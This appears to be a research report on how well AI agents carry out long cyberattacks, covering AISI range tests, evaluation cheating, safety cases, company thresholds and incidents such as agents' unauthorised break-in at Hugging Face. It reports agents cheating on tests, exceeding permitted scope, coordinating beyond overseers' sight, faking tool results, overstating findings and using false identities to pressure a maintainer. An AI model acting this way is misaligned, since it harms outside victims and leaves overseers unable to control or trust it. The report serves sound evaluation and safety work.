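Kimi K3's average was level with that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, and this fits the lag AISI had estimated. Measured by the first complete attack, the gap was only a little over three months, though a single success is weak evidence.

Kimi K3 was also tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. In 41 tasks, it never reached the most serious level, full control over what code runs. The strongest models reached that level in an average of 20 tasks. A model that can complete an attack on a weakly protected network may therefore still be unable to break into well-made software.

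UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, so those models' scores overstate what an ordinary user could do with them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### A harder range with no planted route

The designers of The Last Ones built in a chain of weaknesses that leads from one end of the network to the other. An agent on that range is therefore looking for a route that is certain to exist, whereas a real network may not have one.

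AISI has since built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber defence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest so far, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no route through it that AISI planted deliberately. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI had again disabled the models' cyber safeguards.

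Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at Zero Energy, a simulated network. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. If the model's true success rate were below about 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row less than 5% of the time. Thesis9 also reports that an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. Its success rate on a correctly built version could be lower.

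The jump from no successes to success on every attempt probably exaggerates the difference between the two generations of models. On Irregular's scenarios, the gain was large but less extreme, from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. A gain like that could produce a much larger gap on a long attack, because differences in reliability at each step compound. Alternatively, the older model might have lacked one essential skill, in which case it would have failed every time however careful it was.

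The first complete attack on a weakly defended range came eight months before this result. The pace surprised AISI, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

The stronger controls are weaker than the best available. Irregular also gave GPT-6 Astra 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware, again with no planted flaws. The model solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest of the four groups, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Each challenge concerns a particular product, while Zero Energy is a network with many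 parts, and an attacker needs only one route through it.

### Missing defenders and alarms

All AISI's published range results come from networks with no human defenders. The first two ranges also have no defensive software, and they don't penalize agents for actions that would set off an alarm. Zero Energy has better controls, but Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching it either.

Alarms would make a long attack less likely to succeed. Suppose each of 32 steps carries a 2% chance that someone notices and shuts the attacker out. An agent that makes no mistakes would then succeed 52% of the time, or 19% if the chance were 5% per step. An agent would actually risk detection more than 32 times, because agents try many things that don't work before completing a step, and a failed attempt can draw attention as easily as a successful one. On an unguarded range, an agent can keep trying,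 which is also why large token budgets improve its results there.

Irregular's scores suggest that leaving defenders out of a test matters more as models improve. Such a test doesn't measure how well a model avoids detection. Success at avoiding detection rose only from 51% to 52% between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, while every other score in the table rose more.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) directly tested the effect of adding AI defenders to simulated networks. Depending on the network, the attacking agent achieved 41% to 100% of its goals without defenders and 0% to 55% with them.

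| Simulated network | Without a defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| Small networks of 6 and 30 machines | every flag captured | none, with the best defensive strategy |
| Military intelligence exercise | all 16 machines taken over | none |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines taken over | about 6, at a third of the speed |

The defenders both repaired weaknesses and watched for intruders, so the experiment does not show how much each helped. On the small networks, a session lasted only an hour and the defenders finished their first round of repairs within 15 minutes, which may have blocked the attacker's way in before it got far. Those repairs would take longer in most companies, where staff have to keep the systems running for other users while they make them.

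On the company network, a smaller defending model detected the attacker ten times as fast as Claude Opus 4.6 did, but did not contain the attack. It failed to change the compromised passwords and locked itself out, and the attacker took over 11 machines, as many as with no defender.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that such ranges will stay useful as models improve, because better models will strengthen both sides. This is plausible but untested. They published in April 2026, before the Astra models existed, and no public result yet shows how those models perform against an active defender. AISI said in April and May that it planned to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* also calls for tests with active defenders, arguing that single challenges are nearly saturated and undefended ranges may soon be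 too.

AISI's first two ranges also start after the attacker has got into the network. Getting in can be a long task with different demands, and the agent in AISI's 2023 phishing demonstration failed at this stage. That agent is several generations out of date, so its failure is weak evidence about current models, but a high score on these ranges doesn't show that they can get into a network.

AISI concluded from the first complete attacks that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access and someone had directed it to do so. AISI said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended networks.

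### Cheating and faulty tests

A range score is also reliable only if the agent follows the rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the scope of the task or against its rules. Security tests need to set these limits carefully because the task itself is to break into systems. An agent may attack the target but not, for example, the software that runs the test. Some agents did attack that software, and others searched the internet for solutions.

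AISI used a language model to search the transcripts for attempts to cheat and found them in every model it examined. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports five models and a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower limits because the search can miss cases. More capable models did not generally cheat more often, which suggests to AISI that training details matter more than ability.

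Asking the models about the attempt was not a reliable check, because they did not always admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it.

Cheating can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on whether evaluators notice it and how they count it. Suppose an agent can honestly solve 30% of tasks and cheats successfully in 14% of its attempts, regardless of whether it could have solved the task. If nobody notices, its score is about 40%. If the evaluators notice every case and count it as a failure, its score is about 26%, although some of those attempts might have succeeded honestly. The choice of how to count cheating made a far larger difference to METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. With only ten attempts on a simulated network, one unnoticed case could make a model that never finishes appear to have finished once.

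AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability score and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has affected its published results. Cheating is therefore an unlikely explanation for Mythos Preview's repeated completions or for the 12-out-of-12 result on Zero Energy. But reviewers could miss cheating, and AISI expects it to become harder to detect as models improve.

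One attempt can also affect the results of another. RAND found that one model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already done to the same target. Evaluators who don't fully reset a range between attempts would credit the second model with the first one's work.

Faults in a test can lower scores too. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs in which AISI used seven models to compare a new range with an existing one. It is mainly about ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet, but it also records that some instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without going beyond the permitted scope. Given those instructions, an agent could fail a range it was able to solve because it followed the rules, or might appear to succeed by breaking them. AISI is now adding checks that each task is correctly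 specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route.

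## What agents have done on real systems

Since 2025, AI agents have also carried out long sequences of actions on real systems. Some worked for hackers and some for the systems' owners. Others were being tested and went beyond the limits their evaluators intended.

### An espionage campaign in 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding scaffold, to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

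Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, meaning the hands-on steps of each attack. People chose the targets and deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. They also approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to reach further machines, and the final choice of which data to take. Anthropic gives two examples of how the time was divided:

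| Part of the attack | Claude's time | Human operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
| Extracting and sorting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

The 80 to 90% figure measures the agents' share of the work, not how long they could continue alone. In these examples, they worked for a few hours at most before a person reviewed the results, though in that time they may have done work that would take a person much longer.

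The campaign lasted longer than any of these stretches, and operations could resume after several days. Much of that continuity came from the attackers' scaffold, software that split each attack into small tasks for separate Claude agents, tracked progress and managed the move from one phase to the next. Claude also kept notes on what it had found. *LongHorizon-Harness* similarly gives each agent short jobs and keeps a lasting record outside the agent's context. The campaign is therefore evidence that a whole system could sustain an attack for days, but not that one model could keep track of the plan by itself.

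Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. AISI's 2024 agents similarly treated unfinished subtasks as complete.

Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the affected organisations. Anthropic is the only source for most of these facts. Its report does not name the victims or include technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that other defenders could search for in their own records. Outside security researchers criticised this omission, and some doubted that the attackers could have got Claude to do so much more work autonomously than other users had.

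Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so its estimate could miss work that the group did by hand or with other tools. Part of its evidence for autonomy is that Claude made several requests per second at peak times. A person could not have typed each command at that speed, but ordinary scanning software works just as fast without making difficult decisions.

### Later threat reports

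Anthropic said that people still closely directed an earlier operation, which it identified in June 2025. By 2026 it was reporting cases involving very little human labour. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) describes one in which attackers took data belonging to about 200 customers of a software provider. According to Anthropic, AI agents did nearly all the work.

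Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in its cyber cases used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, so the cases don't show what attackers could do with the more capable Fable and Mythos models.

These cases also don't show how much of all hacking is autonomous, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel ones and warns that they are not typical. *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (Davison, 2026) describes a broader Anthropic study of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. That sample still includes only people whom Anthropic caught using Claude. An attacker who runs an open-weight model on a private machine would not appear in any developer's records.

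### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, without being told to. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether an agent can exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, some with budgets large enough to run for days, and disabled some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

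METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

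Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and shared what they learned. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the test was scored.

| Date in July 2026 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8th, evening | An agent with an impossible task starts the main message board |
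| 10th, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet |
| 11th, 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11th, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12th, about 01:30 | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop at once for unknown reasons |
| 13th | Hugging Face cuts off the remaining agents |
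| 20th | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in |

In its technical report, OpenAI found that the agents went from running code on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

People created the conditions for the attack on Hugging Face, but they did not choose the target or approve any step. They also missed chances to prevent it. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier ExploitGym run whose agents were already using an improvised message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. OpenAI erased the board on 6 July while repairing the system it was on. It resumed its cyber tests the next day, and the agents then built a new board. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

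The operation lasted for days because agents passed work to one another. The agent that started the board gave its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR traced the assignments of nine back to the new agent. Notes and tools stayed on the board after the agents that wrote them stopped running. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material left from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems.

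Compounding errors also limit a group of agents less than a single agent, because no single member has to get every step right. Suppose an attack has five steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any one of them. A single agent would complete all five about once in ten billion attempts. If 700 agents work independently and share every discovery, the group has a 99.9% chance of working out each step and a 99.6% chance of completing all five. A real group would do less well, because copies of the same model tend to fail at the same things.

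METR concluded that the agents, working as a group, reached some milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. It was less sure how much coordinating helped them overall and how much it distracted them from their goal.

The agents were looking for a general way to pass impossible tasks, but they did not find one in the period METR studied. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct answers, but they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check. OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had.

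AISI noticed in 2024 that agents sometimes invented constraints. The OpenAI agents had better grounds for their mistake, because their instructions ruled out other approaches and the published description of ExploitGym suggested that a scorer would check. One agent also made a simpler error of judgement when Hugging Face cut off access. It decided that the service was probably overloaded and waited for it to recover.

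The facts of this case are better established than those of the 2025 campaign. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and the two companies later found some of the same stolen credentials in separate investigations. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also confirmed METR's count of the agents involved.

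METR's investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which made errors and tended to accept the other agents' view of events. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out better-hidden ones.

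### AISI's July 2026 incident

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in an AISI test that involved a simulated network also acted against people outside the test. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and the models' cyber safeguards were off.

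Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting the change, but the maintainer refused. The agents also cooperated across runs. One left accounts and materials online, and later agents found and used them.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting harm outside the test, but said several attempts nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

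The agent in AISI's 2023 phishing demonstration could not finish setting up an email account. The 2026 agent created several online identities, contacted real people and changed its approach when someone challenged it. It could therefore carry out far more of a long deception, though it still failed to persuade the maintainer.

The faulty instructions in this test explain only part of the behaviour, because agents also took unauthorised actions when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended.

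AISI initially could not tell whether the agent had understood that its targets were real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied this by recreating the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results. An agent's written belief that it is in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that it would behave better on a real system.

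UK AISI published these findings in October, on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In September, UK AISI had reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

Outside experts disagree about how much of this to attribute to the agents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and warns that talk of rogue AI can hide the human decisions behind an incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, puts more weight on the agents repeatedly choosing routes that their operators had not authorised, and on this happening with several developers' models.

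The evidence on autonomy fits both views. People gave the agents a hacking task, the tools and an internet connection. The agents then chose real targets and planned the attacks without further instruction.

### An authorised attack on AISI's platform

UK AISI has also used agents to attack its own research platform. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which it published in July 2026, describes a two-week exercise on a staging copy of the platform that had the same defences as the live version but no real data. The agents started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach information that a researcher should not be able to see.

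One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data, using less than £150 worth of tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it. They have since fixed the fault.

The price doesn't include the time AISI's engineers spent building the automated test and checking the models' findings against the code and the running system. AISI also tried having agents review the source code without attacking anything. This was the easiest method to start but took the most staff time, because the agents reported many faults as serious that turned out to be minor, deliberate or already dealt with elsewhere. Claude also exaggerated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign, and in both cases people had to separate the real results from the false ones.

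In a third method, a security researcher approved each of the model's actions and followed up the best leads by hand. This turned up the same fault as the automated test, so the agent did not need step-by-step human guidance to find at least this fault.

### How often such attacks succeed

The Hugging Face break-in shows that a large group of agents can get into a real company's systems from outside without a person directing the attack. But known cases don't show how often such attacks succeed, since ten known successes could come from 20 attempts or from 20,000. Failed attacks rarely become public, so agents look more reliable than they are. Public cases also leave out successful attacks that nobody noticed, so they understate how common attacks are.

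A few of these cases include a count of attempts. The 2025 campaign succeeded against a handful of about 30 targets, but that rate depends on how well those organisations were defended and how much the operators helped. At AISI, Mythos 5 went beyond the test and took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs. This figure doesn't measure how often it succeeded, and the faulty instructions may have raised it.

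Companies can also search their own records for cases that nobody had noticed. Anthropic did this after four incidents in which Claude was told during an evaluation partner's tests that it was in a simulation without internet access, but was mistakenly connected to the internet. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts flagged by a first scan and found the four known incidents but no others as severe. This suggests that serious cases were rare in Anthropic's tests, although an AI reviewer can miss cases and the search did not cover criminals' use of Claude.

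### Comparison with the simulated networks

The 2025 campaign succeeded about seven months before any model finished The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed only half of that range's steps on average. These results are compatible because people approved and checked the work in the real campaign. The attackers could also try many organisations and needed only some to be vulnerable, while an agent on a range has only one network to attack. An attacker with a 10% chance against each of 30 independent targets would have a 96% chance of getting into at least one.

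By July 2026, the best American models were finishing The Last Ones in six or seven of ten attempts, so AISI's five-step route is well within what we would expect from the range results. The Hugging Face break-in is harder to compare with those results. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the better-defended Zero Energy range, but most of the agents at Hugging Face used a different model. Hundreds of those agents also shared their discoveries, so their success does not show that one agent could have done the same alone.

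The OpenAI agents also had to get into Hugging Face from the internet, a stage that AISI's first two ranges leave out. They took about 30 hours to get from finding working credentials to running their own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers.

None of these cases is a good test of agents against an active security team. Hugging Face cut off access about two days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, and by then most of the agents had already stopped for another reason. In UK AISI's exercise on its own platform, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system detected unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to obtain credentials, but UK AISI does not report whether those alerts came early enough for a security team to stop the attack.

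## What a limit on software tasks shows about cyberattacks

AISI's 2024 tests did not include a long cyberattack, so anyone who found them reassuring about attacks was relying on an inference from software projects. AISI did not set out that inference in full. It needs four premises:

- A serious attack requires a long chain of steps that depend on one another.
- The skills it takes resemble those of software engineering.
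- AI agents fail at long software tasks.
- The tests drew out what the models could do.

If all four premises are true, agents cannot yet carry out a serious attack alone. Someone who is 90% sure of each premise, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only 66% sure that all four are true (0.9⁴). If a premise is false, the conclusion could still be true, but the software tests would no longer support it.

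### How well each premise holds

AISI estimates that the 32 steps of The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which supports the idea that serious attacks are long. But a short attack can also do serious damage. In AISI's exercise on its own research platform, five steps were enough to reach other users' data. The length of an attack depends largely on the victim's defences, and one exposed password can save an intruder many hours of work. Attackers can also divide a long attack into short jobs, as the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign did, so they do not always need an agent that can follow it from beginning to end.

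The skills needed for software engineering and cyberattacks overlap only partly. AISI describes software engineering as "a skillset related to cyber, but broader". An agent that doesn't understand what users want might fail to build a good web application, yet still find the flaw that lets an intruder read the application's database. Attacks also need skills that software projects rarely test, such as avoiding detection and deceiving people. Software results can therefore make an agent look either less or more dangerous than it is. The similar doubling times for software and cyber tasks don't rule this out, because one horizon could stay four times as long as the other while both grew at the same rate.

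The models AISI tested in April 2024 failed at long software tasks. The best models now have a time horizon of about a working week on self-contained tasks with a clear goal, but agents still fail at much of the ordinary work that takes people a few hours. A cyberattack usually has a clear goal, as a benchmark task does, but it resembles ordinary work in that the network is unfamiliar and nobody designed it to be solvable.

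The 2024 tests probably understated what the models could do, because AISI used a simple scaffold and small token budgets. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its own 2024 tests lacked basic techniques, such as taking the best of several attempts or asking the model to reason in writing, though it considers a serious underestimate unlikely. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that outsiders may work much harder than a model's evaluators did to get the most out of it.

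The conclusion was still probably right in May 2024. The same models did badly even on short software tasks and university-level security puzzles, so a better scaffold was unlikely to make them capable of a 20-hour attack. By 2026, tests on simulated networks had shown that the conclusion no longer held for weakly defended networks.

### The argument as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In November 2024, AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a template for safety cases about AI and cyberattacks.

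The template sets out an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it could not do serious harm even without safeguards. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* points out that developers make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability tests to show that a model is safe. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, break it into steps that other people can check:

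1. The developer lists the ways in which the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a person without technical training who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer must test at least the easiest cases.
2. The developer chooses tasks that stand in for the real attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and shows that they predict success in realistic conditions.
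3. The developer sets a pass mark by measuring how well people of different skill levels do without the model. In the example, the model must not raise an untrained person to the level of a security apprentice.
4. The developer tests the model and shows that the tests drew out its full ability.

The last step can take a lot of work. At the most demanding standard, evaluators give the model tools and a scaffold, train it further on relevant data, and keep improving the set-up until they see no more avoidable failures and further effort brings little gain. Independent reviewers should read the transcripts. Evaluators also have to consider whether the model is sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on the test. Goemans and colleagues thought sandbagging very unlikely in 2024 models, but AISI later found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to.

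Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that does not exist yet. For such attacks, the template relies on monitoring after release, a plan for revising the safety case, and the ability to take the model offline quickly, which developers of open-weight models lack.

The template also asks for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly on. A government might train the model on a private collection of software flaws and get better results than the evaluators could.

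AISI's software finding would be weak evidence in such a safety case. The template starts with the easiest harmful act, because a model that can't do that almost certainly can't do a harder one. The inference from the 2024 tests is based on one of the hardest acts, a whole attack without human help, and a model that fails at this may still be able to help a person attack. Software projects are also a less direct substitute for an attack than security challenges are, and AISI did not compare the models' scores with those of different kinds of attacker.

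The template's worked example covers only AI that helps a human attacker. Goemans and colleagues left autonomous attacks to later research because the necessary abilities were still speculative, but twenty months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Early advocates of inability arguments expected them to stop working. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one without claiming that it would be sound, even for near-future systems. AISI warned that confidence in an inability argument should fall as a model's scores approach the danger level. Developers would then need to show that their safeguards work, but this argument would usually still depend on some claims about what the model can't do.

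### Why an attacker can use an unreliable agent

Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30% and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten more attempts is about 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰). If the true rate is about 7%, the bottom of the plausible range, that chance is roughly 50%.

Attackers and software teams can both rerun an agent, but someone on the software team has to check each result. An attacker often knows immediately whether an attempt worked, for example when a stolen password opens an account. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI saw a link between models working autonomously for longer and brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries many possibilities until one works.

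Trying a password can also set off an alarm. If the victim notices a failed attempt and shuts the attacker out, no further attempts are possible. The table shows the chance of at least one success in up to ten attempts if detection ends the series:

| Chance of success per attempt | No failures detected | 20% of failures detected | 50% of failures detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 97% | 68% | 46% |
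| 10% | 65% | 34% | 18% |

When the victim detects half of failed attempts, allowing more than ten attempts barely changes the result, because by then the attacker has almost always succeeded or been detected.

Retries also help less if attempts fail for the same reason. Suppose an agent can always break into 30% of networks and never into the rest. Ten attempts on one network have only a 30% chance of success, but one attempt on each of ten networks has a 97% chance of getting into at least one. Repeated attempts are therefore more useful to a criminal who will rob any company than to a spy who wants one company's secrets.

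Horizons at 50% and 80% success can understate what an attacker could do with an agent, because a failed attempt may do the attacker little harm. The 10% horizon is about 13 times the 50% horizon on a METR-style curve with a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, and 3.3 times under Ord's half-life model. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might therefore succeed one time in ten at tasks that take a person about 25 hours on the METR-style curve, or about seven hours under Ord's model. GPT-4's 50% horizon was under four minutes, so even the larger multiple gives it a 10% horizon of less than an hour. A few retries would not have been enough for the models of 2024 to complete a 20-hour attack.

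A person can also do the steps that an agent can't. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time. Alone, it would finish about 3% of its attempts. If a person checks the work after every eight steps and has the agent redo any faulty block, the agent will need about nine blocks on average to finish, including repeats, compared with four if it made no mistakes. In the 2025 espionage campaign, a few minutes of an operator's time supported hours of work by Claude. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises companies to identify the stages of an attack at which AI would help most. An agent that can do only those stages is already useful to an attacker, even though it would fail a test of whole attacks.

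### How long a limit lasts

Going from a one-hour horizon to a 20-hour horizon takes about 4.3 doublings (log₂ 20). That is about 20 months at AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, or about 35 months at its earlier estimate of eight months.

Neither figure is a forecast. AISI calls its fitted curve an imperfect model and not a prediction. The curve summarises results from a small number of models on one set of tasks with a fixed token budget. AISI had described the eight-month figure as an upper bound, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then broke both trends. The improvement between Mythos Preview's two checkpoints suggests that abilities can jump without a new model release.

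Progress so far has been at least as fast as the shorter estimate. In software, the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about an hour in February 2025, 12 hours a year later and roughly 40 hours by November 2026, so the rise from one hour to 20 took between 12 and 21 months. In cybersecurity, the 50% horizon AISI measured had passed an hour by mid-2025, and a model first finished the 20-hour cyber range about ten months later, in April 2026. This second comparison is rough, because the model had a much larger token budget on the range and finished it in only three of ten attempts.

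Spending more on tokens can have the same effect as waiting for better models. When AISI gave the best models more tokens, their 80% cyber horizon rose from two hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at 4.7 months per doubling. A limit measured with a small budget may therefore not apply to an attacker who can afford a larger one.

A claim about one model usually stays true longer than a claim about AI agents in general, which becomes false as soon as any model can do the task. GPT-4 still can't complete a 20-hour attack, though a better scaffold might get it somewhat further than it got in 2024. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* describes a safety case as something engineers maintain from the start of a system's development until the system is retired. That approach suits a safety case based on a limit that may last only a year or two.

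### Cyber thresholds in company frameworks

The large AI companies have policies on which abilities require stronger safeguards, but these policies differ on whether a model must be able to carry out a long attack by itself to require them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two cyber levels. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes two tiers from a framework Anthropic wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. Google's framework, which also covers Google DeepMind's models, has one level.

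| Level | What the model can do | Is sustained autonomy required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove obstacles to large-scale attacks, by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Only for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Autonomy always, a whole attack only for the second option |
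| Anthropic, Tier 1 | Give meaningful technical help with known methods of attack | No |
| Anthropic, Tier 2 | Carry out whole operations alone, develop new methods and adapt to keep its access | Yes |
| Google, Cyber uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | No |

A limit on long tasks would keep a model out of Anthropic's Tier 2, but the model could still reach Google's threshold, and it could reach OpenAI's High level if it was good enough at finding and exploiting flaws.

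OpenAI's framework lists long-range autonomy separately, as a subject for research with no threshold. It defines long-range autonomy as carrying out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. This is very close to the ability that AISI found missing in 2024. In the same document, OpenAI said that its models' limitations had until then given it confidence that they were safe to release, which is an inability argument.

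That confidence did not last. GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of capture-the-flag challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. In December, Axios reported that OpenAI was planning as if every new model might reach the High level. OpenAI later rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level, though it had not shown that Astra had done so. The 2025 framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI tightened its security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported 11 days later that the company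 was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 in September 2026 but said it was getting closer to Tier 2. In one test, the model turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts, though the test left out some of the browser's defences. Anthropic had not yet seen the model develop new methods of attack. Because Tier 2 requires both autonomy and new methods, a model that could carry out a whole large-scale attack alone using only known methods would not qualify for it, even though it would be too autonomous to fit the description of Tier 1.

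By contrast, Anthropic's better-known policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a table of danger thresholds that covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but has no entry for cyberattacks. None of the changes Anthropic listed up to May 2026 added one.

Google defines its threshold by how much harm a model would add compared with a world without generative AI. This includes harm from helping human attackers, which a test of autonomy would miss. But expected harm is hard to measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its harm estimates for chemical, biological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because so little data exists. There is more data on past cyberattacks, but hardly any of it is about attacks by autonomous agents. Google considers a model safe enough to release if it is below all of the company's thresholds,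 so its policy also relies on an inability argument.

### What defenders can do

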